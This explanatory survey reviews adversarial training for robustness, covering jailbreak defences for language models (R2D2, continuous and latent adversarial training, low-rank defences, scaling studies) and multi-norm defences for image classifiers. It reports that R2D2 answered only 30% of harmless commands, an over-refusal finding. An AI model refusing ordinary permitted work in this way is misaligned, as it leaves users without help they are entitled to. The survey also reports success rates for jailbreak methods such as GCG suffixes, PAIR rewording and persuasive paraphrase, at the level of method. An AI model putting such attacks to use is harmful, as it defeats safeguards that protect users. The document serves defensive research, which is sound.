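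R2D2 saves time by reusing its attacks, an idea it takes from Free adversarial training. It works like this:

1. Keep a pool of 180 attacked requests and draw eight of them for each update.
2. Improve those eight with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the weights with the three-part loss.
4. Every 50 updates, restart 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The published run made 500 updates to Mistral 7B and took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Producing 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

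GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as those where a second language model repeatedly rewords the request. Image classifiers trained against one kind of attack have the same weakness.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical result by Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length can protect against longer suffixes, whose length grows with the square of the training length. That would be a good reason to train on short suffixes, since they are easier to search for.

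### Perturbing the input embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the main method of Xhonneux and colleagues, attacks the model by adding a small vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt. It adjusts these vectors with ten gradient steps, much like PGD on an image. Each vector's ℓ2 norm is at most 5–10% of the average embedding norm, depending on the model. That is probably too small to turn one token into another, so the attacks used in training don't correspond to any text a user could type.

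It was therefore unclear whether CAT would help against attacks made of real words. Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and it considerably improved average robustness to such attacks on all of them. Fine-tuning one of the models the same way but without attacks gave no improvement. Phi-3-mini, a small model, withstood every attack in the main tests when trained with CAPO. However, these tests used only 40 harmful requests. CAT also left Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B vulnerable to requests reworded by another model.

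They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The accompanying p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four data points, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a theory of how models learn from examples in their prompts to offer an explanation for why training on perturbed embeddings protects against altered words.

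The compute required is similar to that of adversarial training for images. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the compute used to train classifiers built from language models. If a forward pass takes 1 unit, ten attack steps take 20. Forward and backward passes for the clean and altered prompts add only 4 more, because CAT uses LoRA and leaves the original weights frozen. The total is 24 units, eight times the 3 units for an ordinary step that trains all the weights.

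A single attack step may be enough. When Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the ten steps in CAPO with one large step, robustness was similar and general ability was slightly worse. One-step training can fail suddenly for image classifiers, so this result needs testing on more models and over longer runs. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* gives the hardest adversarial examples more weight in the loss and leaves the attack unchanged.

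### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the attack deeper in the model, to the hidden vectors that represent each token as it passes through the layers. Later layers tend to represent more abstract features than individual words. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that perturbing these vectors would help remove the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour, whereas they thought ordinary fine-tuning often only suppressed the behaviour.

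Their attack changes the hidden vectors at four layers at once, for example layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama 2 7B, with a separate ℓ2 budget for each layer. It changes only the vectors at prompt positions, and is optimized to make the harmful reply more likely and the safe one less likely. Training with an untargeted version, which only makes the safe reply less likely, protected the model about as well against some attacks and much less well against others.

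Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding attacks and compared the result with refusal training, which uses the toward and away terms without an inner attack. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three runs for the trained models:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
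| Rewording by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training accounted for most of the improvement, except against rewording, where it made no clear difference or made things worse. Adding the inner attacks cut the remaining attack success rates by half or more, but it took nine times the compute and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The true success rates may be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that the automatic grader sometimes counted harmless replies as harmful, but they could still jailbreak the model by hand.

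### How much compute the continuous attacks save

Estimates of how much less computation CAT and CAPO need than R2D2 vary widely. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model to update one attack in R2D2 and 20 to compute one in CAT, a ratio of 128.5. For a whole training run, they report a ratio of 299 between R2D2 and CAPO. They assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with large batches, but *HarmBench* describes 500 updates with eight attacked requests each. At those settings, R2D2's attacks would need about 10 million passes, 19 times CAPO's total.

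The number of passes also doesn't predict time well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Most of R2D2's passes test candidate wordings, and a GPU can run many of these at once.

He and colleagues found smaller compute savings on classifiers. They counted operations per training example, dividing the operations in R2D2's attack search across all its training examples. R2D2 took 22 times as much compute as LAT with Llama 3.1 8B, but about five times as much with Qwen2.5 3B and six times with Pythia 1.4B. Continuous attacks therefore save compute, but how much they save depends on how long R2D2 training runs and how often it reuses its attacks.

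CAT and LAT use about the same amount of compute. A latent attack can stop each backward pass at the layer it perturbs, but if that layer is early, the pass still goes through most of the model.

### Which attacks each method misses

*MIXAT*, whose own method combines reworded requests with embedding attacks, includes a useful comparison of the three older methods. The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B:

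| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 85.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Rewording with persuasive arguments | 87.5% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| Repeated rewording by another model (PAIR) | 97.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 85.0% |
| GCG suffix | 85.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 100.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100.0% | 77.5% | 70.0% | 97.5% |

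The last row also counts two other attacks. This row matters most in practice because a real attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. By that measure, none of the three models is close to safe.

R2D2 is strongest against GCG, the attack it was trained against, and weak against persuasive rewording. Some of its robustness comes from refusing too much. It answered only 30% of a set of harmless commands, whereas CAT answered 97.5%.

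LAT's results depend heavily on the model and training settings. Another version of LAT on Zephyr lowered the bottom figure to 52.5%, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 22.9%, no better than guessing among four answers. The order of LAT and CAT reversed on Llama 3 8B, where at least one attack succeeded for 40.0% of requests with a published LAT model, 82.5% with CAT and 90.0% without a defence.

Different teams can get opposite results for the same attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, almost the reverse of the table. The chat template may be one reason, since it strongly affects how often R2D2 refuses. Each test used only about 40 requests, so small differences mean little, but this one is too large to be just chance.

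Perturbing hidden vectors can also fail when the added text is long compared with the prompt. He et al. tested this on PasswordMatch, where a model checks whether two passwords are the same. The prompts have 12–20 tokens, and the attack adds ten. GCG succeeded 92% of the time without a defence, 88% against LAT and 4% against R2D2. A latent perturbation small enough for stable training may be too small to represent a change of that size. Searching over real words is still worth the compute for a task like this.

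### Low-rank defences and pruned surrogates

In July 2026, He and colleagues published a method that reduces the compute for both halves of LAT. They tested it only on classifiers, which they made by giving each language model a new output layer with two classes. A developer might use such a classifier to filter harmful messages.

For the weight update, they freeze the whole model and train a small correction to its hidden vectors, a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). If h is the hidden vector for a token, ReFT replaces it with

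$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

where R has a few rows that pick out directions in the vector, and W and b are learned. In the simplest case, R picks out the first number in the vector (2, 5, 1). ReFT would then replace the 2 with a value computed from the whole vector and leave the 5 and the 1 alone. The tests used 64 directions, which for Llama 3.1 8B means training about half a million numbers, or 0.0066% of the model's weights.

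The correction works better when it covers more of the prompt. When He and colleagues applied it only to the last token, GCG still succeeded 61% of the time on a film-review task with Pythia 1.4B. Correcting the last 20 tokens lowered this to 26%. Each token's vector depends on those before it, so an attack on an earlier token can get around a correction at the end.

The inner attack uses a surrogate, a copy of the model with 25% of the units in its feed-forward blocks removed. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's weights. To choose which units to keep, the method multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. A unit scores highly if it is active and the loss is sensitive to it. The method computes the perturbation on the surrogate, then trains the full model on that perturbation.

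Pruning 25% of the units cut total compute by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Pruning 50% raised it to 89%. The choice of units matters as much as the number, since pruning a random 25% raised the success rate to 95%. Perturbations found on a badly pruned copy fool that copy, but training the full model on them does little to make it robust.

These are the results of the complete method on film reviews, with operations in trillions per training example:

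| Model | Operations, LAT | Operations, new method | GCG success, no defence | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167.0 | 139.8 | 97% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.4 | 39.2 | 99% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 28.6 | 19.6 | 97% | 14% | 33% |

On average, the new method used 29.6% fewer operations than LAT and trained 0.0118% of the weights. The saving in operations was 16% on the largest model and 41% on Qwen2.5 3B. The 41% saving was partly because the new method attacked Qwen2.5 3B at layer 18 rather than layer 8, where LAT attacked it, and attacking a later layer shortens the backward pass.

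Robustness is substantially lower than with LAT. GCG succeeded about 2.5 times as often on the two smaller models and over seven times as often on Llama. On Qwen2.5 3B, an attack that tries random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 6% against LAT. The tests were fairly easy, with 100 attacked examples and only ten rounds of GCG, so a determined attacker would probably do better against all of these models.

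The memory it saves is a better reason to use the method. Training Qwen2.5 3B took 14.8 GB at its peak, compared with 56.4 GB for LAT, and the method saved 57% on Pythia 1.4B. Training fewer weights saved only 6–15% on ViT-B, probably because that model is smaller. A developer with one ordinary GPU could adversarially train a model that would otherwise not fit in its memory.

### Adversarial training and model size

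The largest public study of how adversarial training changes with model size also uses classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They used six classification tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive, and one further task that measured whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests. Even the smallest models do well enough on most of the classification tasks to allow a fair comparison.

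Making a model larger did not, on its own, reliably make it more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *HarmBench* also found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

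Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 examples with GCG, added them to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They raised the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 during training. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

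Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute in total, because each example has to pass through more weights.

Larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed. All the models trained on attacks that added text at the end of the prompt. When the attack placed its text 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the text came at the start.

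Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of attacker compute against defender compute was below 1 for every model size, so attackers gained more from added compute throughout the range studied. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much.

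However, larger models started from a better position, because attackers needed more compute for the same amount of defence. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates a long way from classifiers, and it compares compute the defender uses once, in training, with compute the attacker uses on each input. The defender in these tests also used GCG, and Howe and colleagues suggest that latent attacks could improve the slope.

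### The compute needed to reach a fixed target

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed this study's public data to estimate how much adversarial training a model needs to reach a fixed level of safety. Canale chose the method and the decision rule before looking at the results. The main analysis used eight Pythia spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. It counted all the compute for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until a 128-step GCG attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The success rate had to stay below that level at the next check, and clean accuracy had to stay within two points of its starting value.

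The compute needed, B, grew with the number of weights, N, as

$$B \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would need 10^0.60, or about 4, times as much compute for its defence. The interval allows anything from 2.6 to 6 times. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. The larger model therefore needs about 4/10, or 0.4, times the share of its pretraining compute. In the data, that share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

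This is consistent with the finding that larger models use compute less efficiently. Defending a larger model takes more compute in absolute terms, but less as a fraction of the compute the developer has already used.

The exponent was also below 1 on the other three tasks, at 0.35 to 0.49, though one result was too uncertain to classify. A bigger concern is that the training procedure changed with model size. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest five, so attacks became stronger more slowly for small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute the small models needed and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but their sizes span too narrow a range to settle the matter. Their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

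The result covers Pythia classifiers, not chat models, and it depends on the attack used in training. When the classifiers were trained on random suffixes instead of GCG, no classifier of any size reached the 10% target, and GCG still succeeded at least 15% of the time.

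## Training one model against several kinds of perturbation

A model trained against one kind of attack often stays weak against others, as R2D2 did against persuasive rewording. The reason is easier to see with image classifiers, because the permitted changes have exact sizes.

On CIFAR-10, common budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 12 in the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image by up to 8 brightness levels each. An ℓ1 attacker can change every value by about one level, or change just twelve values across their full range, from 0 to 1. Training on small changes everywhere does little to make a model robust to large changes in a few places.

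*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 48.1% robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm and 59.8% in the ℓ2 norm, but only 7.7% in the ℓ1 norm. Training on ℓ1 attacks instead gave 59.5% in the ℓ1 norm and 22.1% in the ℓ∞ norm. Scale helps somewhat, and AdvXL improved even on norms it had not trained on.

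### Union accuracy

Union accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every one of several attack types. Suppose a classifier faces three attacks on ten images:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| ℓ2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 70% |
| ℓ1 | 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 50% |
| All three | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |

The average of the three accuracies is 60%, but an attacker who can choose the best attack for each image fools the model on seven of the ten. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single accuracy, here 50%, because an image counts towards it only if the model classifies that image correctly under all three attacks. Union accuracy can be much lower if the attacks succeed on different images.

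This limit is useful for reading published results, since many papers report only the average.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one model can be robust to several kinds of perturbation at once. They called two kinds mutually exclusive if robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other, and proved that such pairs exist in a simple classification task.

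Each input in this task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature x₀ and d weak features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, with its mean shifted by η towards the label, but the sum of many weak features predicts the label well. With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, the sum for the positive class has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

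An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04. This moves the average sum from 200 to −200 and cuts the accuracy of a classifier that uses the sum to 2.3%. The strong feature, x₀, moves only from 1 to 0.96, so a classifier that uses it is safe from this attack. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change x₀ from 1 to −1, but it can change the sum by only 2.

Using both kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. After the ℓ∞ attack, an input from the positive class has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that lean towards −1. An input from the negative class has exactly the same statistics after the ℓ1 attack, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100%, so on average the classifier does no better than one that always gives the same answer, which is wrong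 50% of the time.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, a spatial attacker can move the strong feature to another position and hide it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least 50% minus a term that shrinks as the number of positions grows. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

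The theorem depends on the budgets. If the ℓ1 budget in the example were below 1, the attacker could not change the sign of x₀, and a classifier that used only x₀ would withstand both attacks. Real images also have many features of intermediate strength. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their data is much simpler than real data, and that such results need not mean that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice.

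In their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict. Models trained on several attacks usually had 5–10% more error than models trained on each attack separately. The worst case was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where a model trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks had only about 50% robust accuracy. This was partly because the model had learned to mask the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks needed during training. It therefore looked more robust than it was until they tried attacks that use no gradients.

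An attacker could also apply two kinds of change to the same picture. Tramèr and Boneh considered attackers who split their budget, for instance by using half the permitted ℓ∞ noise and half the permitted rotation. Splitting the budget between two norms gives no advantage against a linear classifier, and the results were similar for their CIFAR-10 networks, but mixing noise with rotation made the attack stronger. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) objects that splitting the budget limits the attacker unreasonably. This seems right, because an attacker can rotate a picture by the full amount and then add the full amount of noise. Union accuracy can therefore overstate a model's robustness to combined changes.

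### Ways to combine the losses

The min-max objective still applies with several kinds of perturbation, but the inner attack now has to search several permitted sets. There are four common ways to do this:

- Worst-case training, or MAX, runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss.
- Average training, or AVG, runs every attack and trains on all the results.
- Multi steepest descent, or MSD, runs a single attack that can switch norms at every step.
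- Sampled training picks one attack at random for each batch. Stochastic adversarial training, or SAT, is the simplest version.

If the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks raise the loss on an image to 0.9, 0.5 and 1.6, MAX trains on the 1.6 alone and AVG trains on the mean of 1.0. MAX matches the definition of union accuracy, under which an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. AVG uses every attack computed, but some of the training goes to attacks that the model already handles well.

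At each step, MSD computes one gradient and uses it to try three moves, one each for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Suppose the gradient for three pixel values is 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3. The ℓ∞ move changes all three values by the same amount, the ℓ2 move changes them in proportion to the gradient, and the ℓ1 move changes only those with the largest gradients, which might be just the first. MSD keeps the move that gives the highest loss and continues from there.

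In the earlier count, a ten-step attack takes 20 units of compute and the weight update takes 3. MAX runs three attacks, so it needs about 63 units, or 2.7 times as much as training against one attack. AVG also trains on three images instead of one, which brings it to 69 units, or 3 times as much. Each MSD step needs three forward passes but only one backward pass, for a total of about 43 units, or 1.9 times as much. Sampled training needs no extra compute.

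Croce and Hein compared all four with their own method, E-AT, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust model for three epochs and also trained models from scratch:

| Method | Time per epoch | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned | Union accuracy, fine-tuned | Union accuracy, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 151 s | 83.7% (no fine-tuning) | 7.7% (no fine-tuning) | 6.3% |
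| SAT | 161 s | 83.5% | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 479 s | 84.2% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 466 s | 82.2% | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 306 s | 82.2% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 160 s | 82.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

AVG took three times as long as SAT and did no better. MAX and MSD produced the most robust models when training from scratch, but they beat E-AT by less than two points.

### E-AT and short fine-tuning

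E-AT, or extreme norms adversarial training, saves time by leaving out the ℓ2 attack. For a linear classifier, robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes also gives robustness to any weighted average of the two, because an average can't move the score further than the more harmful of its two parts. These averages include every ℓ2 change up to a length of roughly

$$\varepsilon_2 \approx \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

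On CIFAR-10, the exact value is 0.62, which is above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, with budgets of 255 and 4/255, it is almost exactly 2, the ℓ2 budget Croce and Hein used.

Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and the argument seems to hold roughly for them. When Croce and Hein trained with MAX, the ℓ2 attack almost never gave the highest loss. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned with E-AT, without any ℓ2 attacks in training, had 68.1% robust accuracy in the ℓ2 norm, about the same as a model trained only on ℓ2 attacks.

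For each batch, E-AT picks the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ attack with a probability proportional to the model's recent error rate under that attack. If the error is 90% under ℓ1 attacks and 45% under ℓ∞ attacks, it picks ℓ1 two-thirds of the time. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, this changed union accuracy by at most 0.7 points compared with picking each attack with equal probability.

More importantly, a model that is already robust to one kind of perturbation needs little fine-tuning to become robust to several. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a large WideResNet with E-AT for three epochs. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Each epoch took a little under three hours with the extra training images they used.

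On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT was enough to reach a union accuracy of 21.7–26.7%, depending on the model. The best model, a small vision transformer, rose from 2.7% to 26.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. An epoch took about 6 hours with ℓ∞ attacks, 13.5 hours with E-AT and 20 hours with ℓ1 attacks, which are slower because they need 15 steps instead of five.

The short fine-tuning works only if the model is already robust to at least one kind of perturbation. Starting from an ordinary model gave much lower clean and union accuracy, even after 15 epochs. The total compute therefore includes the original adversarial training, although a developer can often download a model that someone else has already trained this way.

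Training on several norms also helped a little against attacks of other kinds. Croce and Hein tested a larger network against eight such attacks, including stickers, artificial fog and distorted shapes. E-AT's union accuracy was 15.9%, compared with 8.6% for the best model trained on a single norm. An attacker who could choose among the eight would still fool the E-AT model on most pictures.

### Measured conflicts between attacks

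Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured how training on one attack changes robustness to others. They started with an ℓ∞-robust network from Croce and Hein and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for three epochs per attack type. Before and after each round, they tested it against attacks under the three norms and against visible changes such as blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression.

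The changes in robust accuracy across all pairs of attacks added up to −0.355, or −35.5 percentage points. Spread over so many pairs, this is a small average loss, but the individual effects were often large and depended on the direction:

- Training on ℓ∞ attacks improved ℓ2 robustness, while training on ℓ2 attacks reduced ℓ∞ robustness.
- Training on norm-limited attacks helped against most visible changes, but training on most visible changes made the model weaker against norm-limited attacks.
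- JPEG compression did the most damage to other kinds of robustness. Gabor noise, a pattern of fine stripes, helped against many other attacks.

Some of these effects may be temporary. Training on pixelated images lowered robustness to pixelation itself, and Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that three epochs may be too short for the weights to settle.

They explain the losses by how far the weights move. Training on one attack lowers the average loss across two attacks as long as the weights move in a helpful direction and don't go too far. Their approximate limit on the distance is

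$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert < \frac{2\,\lVert\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\rVert\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where R_avg is the average loss, ψ is the angle between its gradient and the gradient for the attack in use, and λ_max measures how sharply the average loss curves. With a gradient of length 0.5, a cosine of 0.4 and a curvature of 10, the limit is 0.04. If the two attacks were better aligned and the cosine were 0.8, the weights could safely move twice as far. At an angle of 90 degrees or more, the formula allows no safe distance at all.

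This suggests switching between attacks often instead of training on one for a long time. Wang, Wei and colleagues' own method, CAS, picks one attack per update. It favours attacks that have recently lowered their own loss or the losses of other attacks, and it sometimes tries neglected ones to keep its estimates up to date. They fine-tuned networks for ten epochs with 21 attack types and compared CAS with other methods. The time is an average over three datasets, and the accuracy is a weighted average over all the attacks on CIFAR-10, not union accuracy:

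| Method | Average robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.5% | – |
| Fixed rotation of attacks | 51.2% | 2,375 s |
| SAT | 51.4% | 2,387 s |
| E-AT's sampling rule | 51.5% | 2,391 s |
| CAS | 51.8% | 2,408 s |
| AVG | 51.5% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of gradients | 52.1% | 47,824 s |

Running all 21 attacks for every update took about 20 times as long and added almost nothing. The sampling rule mattered little on CIFAR-10, where CAS was only 0.4 points ahead of random sampling. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, CAS had a larger lead, with 57.8% compared with 55.9%. Most of the benefit seems to come from switching attacks frequently, however the program chooses the next one.

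### Separating attacks by frequency

Training against colour changes conflicts especially badly with training against norm-limited attacks. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) explains this with the input gradient g, which shows how sensitive the loss is to each pixel value. To tell classes apart, a model must respond by at least some amount C to changes in a useful direction u. The shortest gradient that does this has length C/‖u‖. If the model must also ignore colour, its gradient can have no component in any colour direction, so only the part of u outside those directions can help it tell classes apart.

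Suppose the input has two values, the first of which represents colour, with u = (3, 4) and C = 20. The shortest possible gradient is (2.4, 3.2), with length 4, if the model can use colour, and (0, 5), with length 5, if it must ignore colour. The damage from a small ℓ2 attack is proportional to the gradient's length, so ignoring colour makes the model 25% more sensitive to such attacks. Ignoring colour conflicts with ℓ2 robustness only when colour carries useful information about the class, which it often does.

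TaFD tries to avoid the conflict by giving different attacks different weights. It relies on the fact that norm-limited noise mostly affects fine detail, or high spatial frequencies, while colour shifts affect broad areas, or low frequencies. It works as follows:

1. During training, measure how each type of attack spreads over the frequencies and sort the attacks into six groups.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the group from the picture.
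3. At several points in the main network, filter the features by frequency and send them to one of six sets of weights, according to the predicted group.

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, TaFD averaged 31.9% robust accuracy over two norm-limited attacks and five colour attacks. The next best methods, including plain averaging, reached 25.6%. TaFD's ℓ∞ accuracy was 13.6%, compared with 25.5% for RAMP, a method designed for several norms, but RAMP's accuracy fell to 1.8% under one colour attack. Xie and colleagues don't report union accuracy, but it can be at most 13.6% for TaFD, 7.3% for plain averaging and 1.8% for RAMP.

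Most of the gain seems to come from the separate weights. The average was 26.0% with a single set of weights for all attacks and 29.4% with six sets and no frequency filtering. Adding the filtering raised it another 2.5 points. TaFD isn't the best method in every setting, since on Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-34 it scored 12.2% and another method scored 14.1%.

An obvious way to attack TaFD is to fool the small classifier so that it picks the wrong weights. When Xie and colleagues tried this, ℓ∞ attacks fooled the classifier almost every time, but the main network's robust accuracy didn't fall. They argue that fooling both at once weakens the attack on the main network. This is encouraging, but the choice between sets of weights has no usable gradient, so the attack had to follow an approximate one. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests used only gradient-based attacks, and tests with AutoAttack have shown that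 these can make a defence look much more robust than it is when the defence disturbs the gradient. Adding a gradient-free attack would make the results more convincing.

### Averaging the weights of several models

Another approach is to train separate models and average their weights into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. People often call this network a model soup when the originals are fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model. A developer with one version robust to ℓ∞ changes and another robust to ℓ1 changes could combine them in any proportion and adjust that proportion later without more training.

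The models need the same architecture, or there would be no matching weights to average. They also need similar internal arrangements, which usually means starting from the same weights and not moving too far apart. Consider a tiny network with two hidden units:

$$f(x) = a_1\max(0, w_1x) + a_2\max(0, w_2x)$$

With w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1), the output is always x. Swapping the two units gives w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), which still outputs x. But averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero. Models trained separately from random starting weights can easily have their units in different orders.

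Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, keep the models compatible by bringing them back together during training. One version trains one copy of a network on clean images and another on ℓ∞ attacks. A third, global copy follows a slow moving average of the two:

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\big(\gamma\,\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_2\big)$$

where γ sets the mix. For the first 75 epochs the two copies train independently. After that, the program regularly resets both to the global weights, and they specialize again from there. Each copy can have its own learning rate and other settings, which isn't possible when one model trains on a combined loss.

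The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| AVG, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 89.1% | 46.1% | 58.1% |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Generalist, all three | 88.0% | 43.2% | 63.4% |

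The version with clean and ℓ∞ copies gained almost five points of clean accuracy over ordinary adversarial training and lost no robustness. The clean copy adds only 3 units of compute to the 23 for a ten-step attack. The version with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 copies takes twice as much compute as training on one norm.

The margin over E-AT is probably much smaller than it appears. Wang, Mo and colleagues give a "union" figure of 55.7% for the version with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 copies, but this is the average of the two robust accuracies, and the true union accuracy can't be above 46.2%. They also report only 35.0% ℓ∞ accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy for E-AT, whereas Croce and Hein got 43.0% and 81.9% with a similar network and nearly the same budgets. E-AT also covers the ℓ1 norm.

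On ImageNet, the gains over ordinary adversarial training were only one or two points. The ℓ2 budget there was 64/255 (about 0.25), an eighth of the one Croce and Hein used, so this was a weak test of conflict between norms.

### Stacking two attacks on a language model

Language models raise the same problem with different attacks. *MIXAT* combines two of them. One is paraphrasing, which rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the other is the embedding perturbation from continuous adversarial training. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x and B(ε) is the set of permitted embedding perturbations, there are two ways to combine them:

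$$\text{alternating: } R(x)\,\cup\,\big(x+B(\varepsilon)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{stacking: } R(x)+B(\varepsilon)$$

Alternating means training on paraphrases in some batches and on perturbed versions of the original requests in others, much like sampled training for images. Stacking perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase, so the model trains on requests that differ from the original in both ways. MIXAT stacks the attacks in half of its batches and perturbs the original request in the other half. Using only stacked attacks can leave a model more vulnerable to direct requests, because it trains on too few of them.

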